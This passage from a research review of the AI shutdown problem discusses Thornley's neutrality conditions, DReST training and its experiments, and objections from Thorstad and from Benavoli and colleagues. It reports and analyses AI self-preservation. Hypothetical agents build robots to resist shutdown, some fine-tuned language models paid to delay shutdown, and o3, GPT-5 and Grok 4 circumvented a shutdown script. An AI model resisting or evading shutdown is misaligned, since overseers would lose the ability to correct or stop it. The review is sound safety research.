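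Suppose w can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. Then one option scores higher than another on every valuation exactly when it is at least as good at both lengths and better at at least one. These are the preferences that Neutrality requires. Every V-admissible option is then maximal, so V-admissibility meets the first clause and Thornley's proof works for it too.

The weights must be strictly between 0 and 1, because ties cause the same problem here as they did with the fourth career. If allowing is worth (1, 3) and resisting is worth (1, 2), the two tie on a valuation that puts all its weight on the short length. V-admissibility would then permit resisting, which Neutrality forbids.

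The rules can disagree when the costly-resistance condition fails. Suppose the agent has two ways of allowing shutdown and one way of resisting it.

| | If short | If long |
|---|---|---|
| First way of allowing | 10 | 0 |
| Second way of allowing | 0 | 10 |
| Resisting | 4 | 4 |

These are the same scores as those of the clarinettist's career, the lawyer's career and the orchestra job, so maximality again permits all three options and V-admissibility forbids the third, which in this case is resisting. Under Thornley's second clause, an agent that follows maximality will sometimes resist.

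V-admissibility excludes the middle option whether or not that option is the safe one, so it isn't safer in general. If we swap the labels, the agent can resist shutdown in two ways, worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), or allow it for (4, 4). V-admissibility then forbids allowing shutdown, so the agent has to resist, whereas maximality still permits allowing it.

We also can't count on a coin toss to settle the matter here, although it did for the woman. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin between the options worth (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the first leads to a short trajectory 90% of the time and the second leads to a long one 90% of the time, then 90% of short trajectories come from the first option and 90% of long ones come from the second, so the coin toss is worth (9, 9). If we reverse those probabilities, it is worth only (1, 1), which is worse than the middle option. The earlier result that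 the two rules agree when every lottery is available depends on a lottery's score being the average of its parts' scores, which is not true of these valuations.

### Neutrality+

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. In an example from Thornley, an agent that makes money for its user can exploit an opportunity now or invest for later. Exploiting earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, so it is worth (1, 1). Investing earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second, so it is worth (0, 3). Early shutdown has a probability of only 1%, so the user would want the agent to invest. But exploiting is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late, so maximality and V-admissibility permit both.

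Thornley fills these gaps with a stronger condition called Neutrality+. For each length, the agent has a utility function for lotteries over trajectories of that length. Between same-length lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible lengths, it chooses X if

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what X gives the agent if the trajectory has length i. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the sum. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, investing scores 3 and exploiting scores 2, so the agent invests.

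The sum makes sense only if the utility functions share a scale. Thornley sets the scale using a method based on the work of Frank Ramsey. Consider these two lotteries:

- Early: an even chance of ⟨1⟩ or ⟨0, 0⟩.
- Late: an even chance of ⟨0⟩ or ⟨0, 1⟩.

Early offers an extra dollar if the trajectory is short, and Late offers one if it is long. If the agent is indifferent between them, the extra dollar has the same utility at both lengths. Choosing randomly between the two would not establish indifference, because the agent might have a preferential gap instead. The agent must also reliably choose whichever lottery is improved, for example Early when its ⟨1⟩ becomes ⟨2⟩.

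To derive Neutrality+, Thornley adds transitivity and a weak form of Independence. We can see how the derivation works by comparing investing with exploiting:

1. Neutrality favours investing, at (0, 3), over an even lottery between the two lengths worth (0, 2.8).
2. Moving 1.2 units of utility from the long length to the short one gives (1.2, 1.6). The agent is indifferent to this change, because the common scale makes the gain equal to the loss.
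3. Neutrality favours (1.2, 1.6) over exploiting, at (1, 1). By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to exploiting.

Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries. Thornley argues that a capable agent will compare only these lotteries in deployment. If so, maximality and V-admissibility both require it to choose the option with the highest sum. The agent still has preferential gaps between lotteries of different lengths, but it would face those choices only in training.

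Thornley compares such an agent to an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect how likely each length is. The agent may know that it can affect these probabilities, but it chooses as if it couldn't. Designers can also choose the scales so that the agent behaves as if early shutdown were unlikely, which makes it more willing to invest.

Filling the gaps does not always make resistance less likely. With equal scales, the agent rejects resistance worth (4, 4) when it could allow shutdown for (10, 0) or (0, 10), since resisting sums to 8 and allowing shutdown sums to 10. If resisting were worth (6, 6), its sum would be 12 and the agent would have to resist, whereas plain Neutrality would leave it free to allow shutdown.

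### When resistance is not costly

Thornley discusses two kinds of situation in which the costly-resistance condition fails. One is accidental resistance, as when a paperclip-making agent builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent has diverted no resources from paperclips to resistance, so it may have no better option that allows shutdown.

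Thornley replies that the agent would leave the button alone if it were somewhere else. Its designers can therefore set up several independent ways to shut it down, so the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This is a good answer for one factory, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose projects are large enough to disrupt many of these systems at once.

The agent might also build other agents to help it, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley points out that the easiest way to build them is for the agent to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. To build capable agents that were not neutral, it would probably have to train them, which would raise another alignment problem and be easier for humans to notice.

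The other kind of exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose it thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second timestep. Resisting is now worth (0, 10) and allowing is still worth (1, 3). Resisting is worse at the short length but better at the long one, so Neutrality does not settle the choice between them.

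Under plain Neutrality, maximality and V-admissibility both permit resistance here. Neutrality+ with equal scales requires resistance, because 10 is more than 4. The agent would allow shutdown only if a paperclip counted more than seven times as much in a short trajectory as in a long one. But giving short trajectories that much weight would also make the agent less willing to invest.

Thornley offers several replies:

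- Surviving after allowing shutdown would be good news too, since it would suggest that humans will let the agent pursue its goals. Thornley expects this to matter more, because agents will be less sure about human cooperation than about their own power.
- If surviving after a serious attempt at resistance is evidence of power, surviving after a feeble attempt is stronger evidence. In Thornley's example, the feeble attempt is worth (0, 11), so the agent prefers it to the serious one. But it raises the chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001.
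- The agent will learn less from its survival as it becomes surer of its own power and of how humans will respond, but resistance will still cost resources.
- Humans can make resistance more costly. They can train the agent to dislike it, even if the dislike is weak and patchy, or promise to stop trading with agents that resist.

The second reply is the strongest because it uses the agent's own neutrality to make the agent choose an ineffective form of resistance. It works only if a feeble attempt is available and surviving it is at least as encouraging as surviving a serious one. The first reply is a guess about what future agents will be unsure of, and it could be wrong for an agent that knows its operators well.

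### Plans made before the news arrives

Neutral agents can also have a reason to arrange resistance to shutdown in advance. Thornley adapts an example from a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on the shutdown problem. An agent has an even chance of getting good or bad news. After bad news, it will earn nothing more and have a long trajectory. After good news, it has an 80% chance of early shutdown and will earn another $3 if it survives. It can now build a robot that will resist on its behalf after good news, reducing the chance of early shutdown to 20%.

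If the trajectory is short, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. If it is long, the agent earns $2.50 on average without the robot and $3.33 with it, because more of the long trajectories now follow good news. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the robot if it is free.

Thornley replies that such arrangements use up resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent does worse at both lengths and will not build it. But with equal scales, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would still build it if it cost less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that the cheapest way to build it would probably be easy for humans to notice, and they could then shut the agent down.

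If the agent can commit itself to a plan, it may not need a robot. If resisting requires a small enough sacrifice, the agent may prefer a plan to resist after good news. But once the news arrives, resisting still requires some sacrifice, and Neutrality leads the agent to prefer allowing shutdown. It will then allow shutdown if it abandons plans when it prefers to depart from them, but it will resist if it follows its plans whatever it prefers.

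Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect POST-agents from money pumps. The proposal needs the version that Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, so that the first clause still applies when the agent acts. Petersen's results for agents that know what choices are coming assume that preferences between plans stay the same along the way, so they do not settle this case.

### What trammelling can change

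Thornley replies that trammelling can fill a preferential gap but cannot reverse a preference. A POST-agent has a gap between ⟨1⟩ and ⟨0, 2⟩, but it already prefers Allow to Resist. Its past choices could undermine that preference only if it first chose between ⟨1⟩ and ⟨0, 2⟩ as certainties and later faced the lotteries Allow and Resist. An agent that updates by conditioning cannot go through that sequence, because it would have to give positive probability to trajectories it had once considered impossible.

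This is convincing when resistance makes the agent worse off. But under plain Neutrality, the agent also has preferential gaps between same-length lotteries, and trammelling can fill those. Suppose it once turned down a way of allowing shutdown worth (2, 4), and must now choose between allowing shutdown for (1, 3) and resisting for (0, 10). Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, it can't allow shutdown, because it could have had (2, 4), which it prefers to (1, 3). So it has to resist, although without that history it could have chosen either. Neutrality+ would leave no gap for trammelling to fill, but with equal scales the agent would choose to resist here anyway.

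## Training agents to choose stochastically, and what it costs

If longer trajectories earn more reward, ordinary training will teach an agent to choose them reliably, which means the agent prefers them on Thornley's behavioural definition. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward under which the agent does best by choosing between trajectory lengths at random.

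### The DReST reward

The proposed reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times, and a run earns less if the agent has already chosen that trajectory length more often than the others. If the agent scores c in run number i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the best score the agent could get at the length it chose. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and is 0.9 in the gridworld experiments below. If the agent had divided its earlier runs evenly, each length would have come up (i − 1)/k times, so the exponent is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length minus that even share. Dividing by m removes the advantage of lengths at which the agent can score higher.

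Suppose an agent can choose a short or a long trajectory and has chosen the short one ten times in a row. Choosing the short one again multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while switching to the long one multiplies its reward by 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69.

An agent that remembered its earlier runs would do best by alternating between the two lengths instead of choosing randomly. The trainers therefore make every run look the same to the agent, so it has to use the same probabilities each time. If the agent chooses the shorter length with probability p, then over two runs it chooses the same length twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Repeating a length multiplies the second reward by about 0.95, compared with 1.05 for switching. Repetition is least likely when p is one half, so the agent does best by choosing each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series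 of more than one run, a policy that maximises expected reward chooses evenly between lengths and gets the best possible score at each.

They measure these two results separately. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. The usefulness score is the fraction of the best possible score that the agent gets at the length it chooses, averaged over its choices. An agent that always goes long and then works perfectly scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for neutrality. A high neutrality score is also not the same as Neutrality, the condition that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths.

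### Coins and shutdown buttons

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. In their main example, the agent has four timesteps, or eight if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a four-timestep run and 3 in an eight-timestep run. They trained agents for 131,072 runs with REINFORCE, an algorithm that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, and compared them with default agents rewarded only for coins.

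The default agents learned to press the button almost every time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and took the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the one worth 2 if they had not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents. The trainers don't need to know m exactly. In another gridworld, the researchers left out the division by m and varied one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's, and the neutrality score stayed above 0.5. An agent scores 0.5 if it chooses the less likely length about 11% of the time.

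Each of these agents was tested in the gridworld where it had trained. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, asked whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotation or reflection of a training layout. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these test scores, averaged over five training runs:

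| | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

An agent that chose the less likely length 21% of the time in every gridworld would have a neutrality score of about 0.75, so the DReST agents clearly chose randomly, but not evenly between the lengths. More surprisingly, they were more useful than the default agents, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. The default agents had done better on the training gridworlds, which suggests that they had overfitted to them. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly made the DReST agents less prone to overfitting.

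### Do language models refuse to pay?

In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported a neutrality score of 0.96 for a language model fine-tuned with DReST. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. Option order can distort a test of randomness because a model that always takes the first option will look random if the order varies.

The October update covers four larger models, fine-tuned on 2,048 prompts with the options in random order. Each prompt describes a task and asks the model to choose when it will be shut down and how well it will do the work. In one, the model can shut down after 50,000 timesteps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 timesteps with one scoring 9 or 7. A model that satisfies POST should choose randomly between the 5 and the 9 and avoid the other two.

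On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the DReST models had neutrality scores from 0.65 to 0.88, while default models, trained only on task scores, had at most 0.06. The researchers estimated these scores from eight answers per prompt, and even a model that chose each option with equal probability would average only about 0.90. Nearly all the randomness remained when they compared only answers given with the options in the same order. All the models had usefulness scores of at least 0.99.

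The researchers then tested Neutrality itself, which the models had not been trained on. One prompt asks for a legal brief:

| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 3 (probability 0.65) | 9 (probability 0.35) | 5.1 |
| Pay to delay it | 1 (probability 0.25) | 7 (probability 0.75) | 5.5 |

Paying raises the expected score but lowers the score at both lengths, so a neutral agent never pays. The researchers added a second test after noticing that DReST had made the most difference when the gain in expected score was small. This test used prompts where paying raised the expected score by no more than 0.6. The table shows how often each model paid.

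| | Main test, default | Main test, DReST | Small gains, default | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST made all four models less willing to pay to change the odds of different lengths, but on the main test each still paid at least about two thirds of the time. The model gpt-oss-20b had the highest neutrality score, close to that of an even chooser, and it still paid in three quarters of its answers. An agent can therefore choose almost evenly between guaranteed lengths and still be willing to pay to change the odds. The agent with length bonuses in the previous section was permitted to do the same. POST leads to Neutrality only with the further principle against costly shifts, and these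 models had at best partly learned that principle.

The drop does not seem to come from added randomness alone. If DReST only made answers more random, it would push every rate towards 50%, but on the test with small gains it took Qwen3-14B from 62.1% before any fine-tuning to 44.6%. When delaying shutdown would improve the work, the DReST models still delayed it at least 94% of the time. Raising the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature to make its answers more random barely changed how often it paid. However, the researchers found no setting that made it as random as the DReST version, so they could not compare DReST with an equally random alternative.

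The models only stated what they would do and did not carry out any of the tasks. Some of Granite's answers were cut off by the length limit before giving a decision, up to 12.3% of them on one test after training, and the reported rates exclude these answers.

### No test separates the rules

Under maximality, an agent's choices from pairs determine which options it can choose from larger menus. This isn't true under V-admissibility, so an experiment that compares the rules has to offer the same options both in pairs and together. In the October training set, 85% of the prompts had four options and the rest had two, but the extra options were always worse than another option of the same length, so both rules exclude them. The prompts that tested Neutrality had only two options, and the rules always agree on pairs.

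A suitable test would offer a model three briefs, scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for early and late shutdown. If the model chose randomly from every pair, maximality would permit all three briefs when they were offered together. V-admissibility would exclude the (4, 4) brief, provided its weights ignored how likely each shutdown time is. A model that satisfied Neutrality+ with equal scales would reject the (4, 4) brief even when offered it with only one of the others.

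Testing on larger menus could also reveal an agent that only appears neutral. Suppose a model maximises the expected ratio of its score to the best score available at the same length, which resembles c/m in the DReST reward. In the legal-brief example, leaving shutdown alone gives the best score at both lengths, so it is worth 1. Paying is worth 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.75 × 7/9, or about 0.67, so the model refuses to pay, as a neutral agent would.

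The model's choice changes if we add a third option with the same shutdown probabilities as paying, which scores 10 if shutdown is early and 0 if it is late. The best early score rises to 10, so leaving shutdown alone is now worth 0.65 × 3/10 + 0.35 × 1, or about 0.55, while paying is worth 0.25 × 1/10 + 0.75 × 7/9, or about 0.61. The third option is worth only 0.25, so the model pays. Its choice from the original pair would have suggested that it was safe, but its preferences depend on the menu. Thornley's proof rules out paying here only for an agent that keeps its preference against paying when the menu grows.

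### The duplicate problem

Neither maximality nor V-admissibility determines how often an agent should take each permissible option. Suppose an agent can choose one short trajectory or one long one. If it chooses evenly between them, it takes the short one half the time. If it then gets a second long trajectory, exactly as good as the first, all three options are permissible, and choosing evenly among them means taking the short one a third of the time. An agent that first chooses evenly between lengths still takes the short one half the time.

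| Options available | Chance of going short, even between options | Chance of going short, even between lengths |
|---|---|---|
| One short, one long | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One short, two long | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One short, nine long | 1/10 | 1/2 |

Duplicates are common because an agent can often collect the same coins by several routes. A longer run usually allows more routes, so choosing evenly among routes would favour long trajectories. DReST avoids this by counting lengths rather than routes. The agent does best by choosing a short trajectory half the time, however many equally good long routes there are.

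Either way, the agent chooses at random, so on Thornley's definition it still has no preference between short and long and satisfies POST. The neutrality score also does little to distinguish the two methods. An agent that chooses evenly between options still scores 0.92 with two long options, and 0.47 even with nine. The October prompts offered equal numbers of short and long options, with only one best option at each length, so we cannot tell from them which method a model had learned.

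The problem becomes more serious outside training, where any action might lead to a short or a long trajectory, so the agent can't choose a length first. Suppose the agent gives up nothing by resisting shutdown, and has one permissible way of allowing it and nine permissible ways of resisting it. If it chooses among these ten options with equal probability, it resists 90% of the time. Choosing first between allowing and resisting would reduce this to 50%, but DReST does not train the agent to group its options that way.

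Gerasimou's decoy rule would cause a different problem. If any option on the menu is better than another, the rule permits only options that are better than something on the menu. In the four-option prompts, the best short option is better than the weaker short one, and the best long option is better than the weaker long one, so the rule permits both of the best options. If the weaker short option is removed, the best short option is no longer better than anything, and the agent has to choose the best long one. Anyone who writes the menu could therefore control when the agent shuts down by adding an inferior option of the desired length. The October training prompts had either two or four options, balanced between the lengths, so an agent following this rule would have behaved like one following maximality. The two agents would behave differently on a prompt with three options.

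### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality reduces performance too much. In his example, pressing a button gives an agent in a gridworld five timesteps instead of two, which lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button, but a DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra timesteps would bring.

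Suppose the short run is worth 1 coin and the long run 100. The ordinary agent gets 100, and the DReST agent gets 50.5 on average. Both can have a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each agent only with what it could have achieved at the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but maximising it would require the agent to prefer the longer run. So their finding that DReST agents were more useful does not answer Thorstad.

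Thornley would reply that real-world agents never choose between lengths that are certain, and that Neutrality+ makes agents useful when they choose between lotteries. This reply works when the agent only has to be patient, as in the earlier investment example.

But it does not help when the agent has to give something up for more time. Suppose the button is slightly out of the way, so the agent has to give up the first coin to reach it, and the agent can collect the other 100 coins whenever it survives.

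| | Coins if short | Coins if long | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the button | 1 (probability 0.95) | 101 (probability 0.05) | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 (probability 0.05) | 100 (probability 0.95) | 95 |

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ignores the button, because 102 is more than 100. It loses about 94% of the coins it could have expected, compared with about half in the version where the lengths were certain. Changing the scales makes no difference, because ignoring the button is better at both lengths. Thorstad's objection to Neutrality+ is therefore stronger here than in his own example.

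The agent's reluctance to pay for more time is also supposed to stop it from resisting shutdown. In the table, pressing the button could equally stand for disabling an off switch. The loss of performance is unavoidable if the agent must not pay to extend its own life, but operators who want the 100 coins can give it more time at the start. This will often be a small inconvenience. The problem is more serious when only the agent knows that the extra time would be worth having, or when its job includes keeping itself running, for example by renewing access to a server.

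Thorstad also questions whether agents would resist shutdown often enough to justify the drawbacks of this training. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that nothing in the experiment was dangerous, and that once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance came from one model. The experiment suggests that telling a model to allow shutdown is not always enough, though it does not show how agents would behave in a catastrophe.

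### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss the same experiment and propose that shutdown instructions should take lexical priority over everything else. An agent with this priority first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and considers how well each does the task only if they tie on obedience.

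Benavoli and colleagues model an agent that learns what a person wants from the choices she makes. If her preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, the value of an option is the sum of a task score and a shutdown score. The agent may seek shutdown when nobody wants it if shutting down always has the higher shutdown score, and it may resist shutdown if staying on always does. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the shutdown score depend on the person's instruction, so that shutting down scores higher if she has asked for it and staying on scores higher if she has not.

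No finite score for obedience is large enough to ensure that an agent always obeys. If obeying were worth as much as 100 discovered facts, an agent that could discover 101 by disobeying would disobey. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make obedience infinitely more valuable than the task. This violates the Archimedean property, the assumption that enough of a smaller value can always outweigh a larger one.

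An agent with these priorities can rank all its options, so it needs neither maximality nor V-admissibility to choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues call for incomplete preferences mainly because of the people who give feedback during training. Trainers often ask them which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Someone forced to choose may choose differently the next time, and the agent will then wrongly treat her as irrational.

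Lexical priority also avoids Thorstad's cost. If nobody has asked the agent to shut down, it can press the button in his gridworld and collect all the coins. But the proposal makes several demands of its own:

- The agent has to learn that the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues say this is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.
- The priority has to cover interference with the instruction as well as disobedience. Otherwise the agent could stop the person from giving the instruction and then carry on with its task.
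- The agent needs a way to handle small risks of disobedience. If it compares options by their probability of obeying, it will abandon its whole task to reduce a one-in-a-million risk to one in two million. One remedy is to ignore differences below some threshold, but the agent could then accept many small risks that add up to a large one.

The last difficulty does not arise for a neutral agent, which gives no weight to changes in the probability of shutdown. But something like the first could, since training an agent to satisfy POST reliably may be as hard as giving it the right goals. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports Thornley's hypothesis that POST is easier to teach, because it is fairly simple and trainers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts. In simple cases, trainers can also easily check whether an agent obeys a shutdown instruction, but not whether it has discouraged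 someone from giving one. The researchers plan to test the hypothesis by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.
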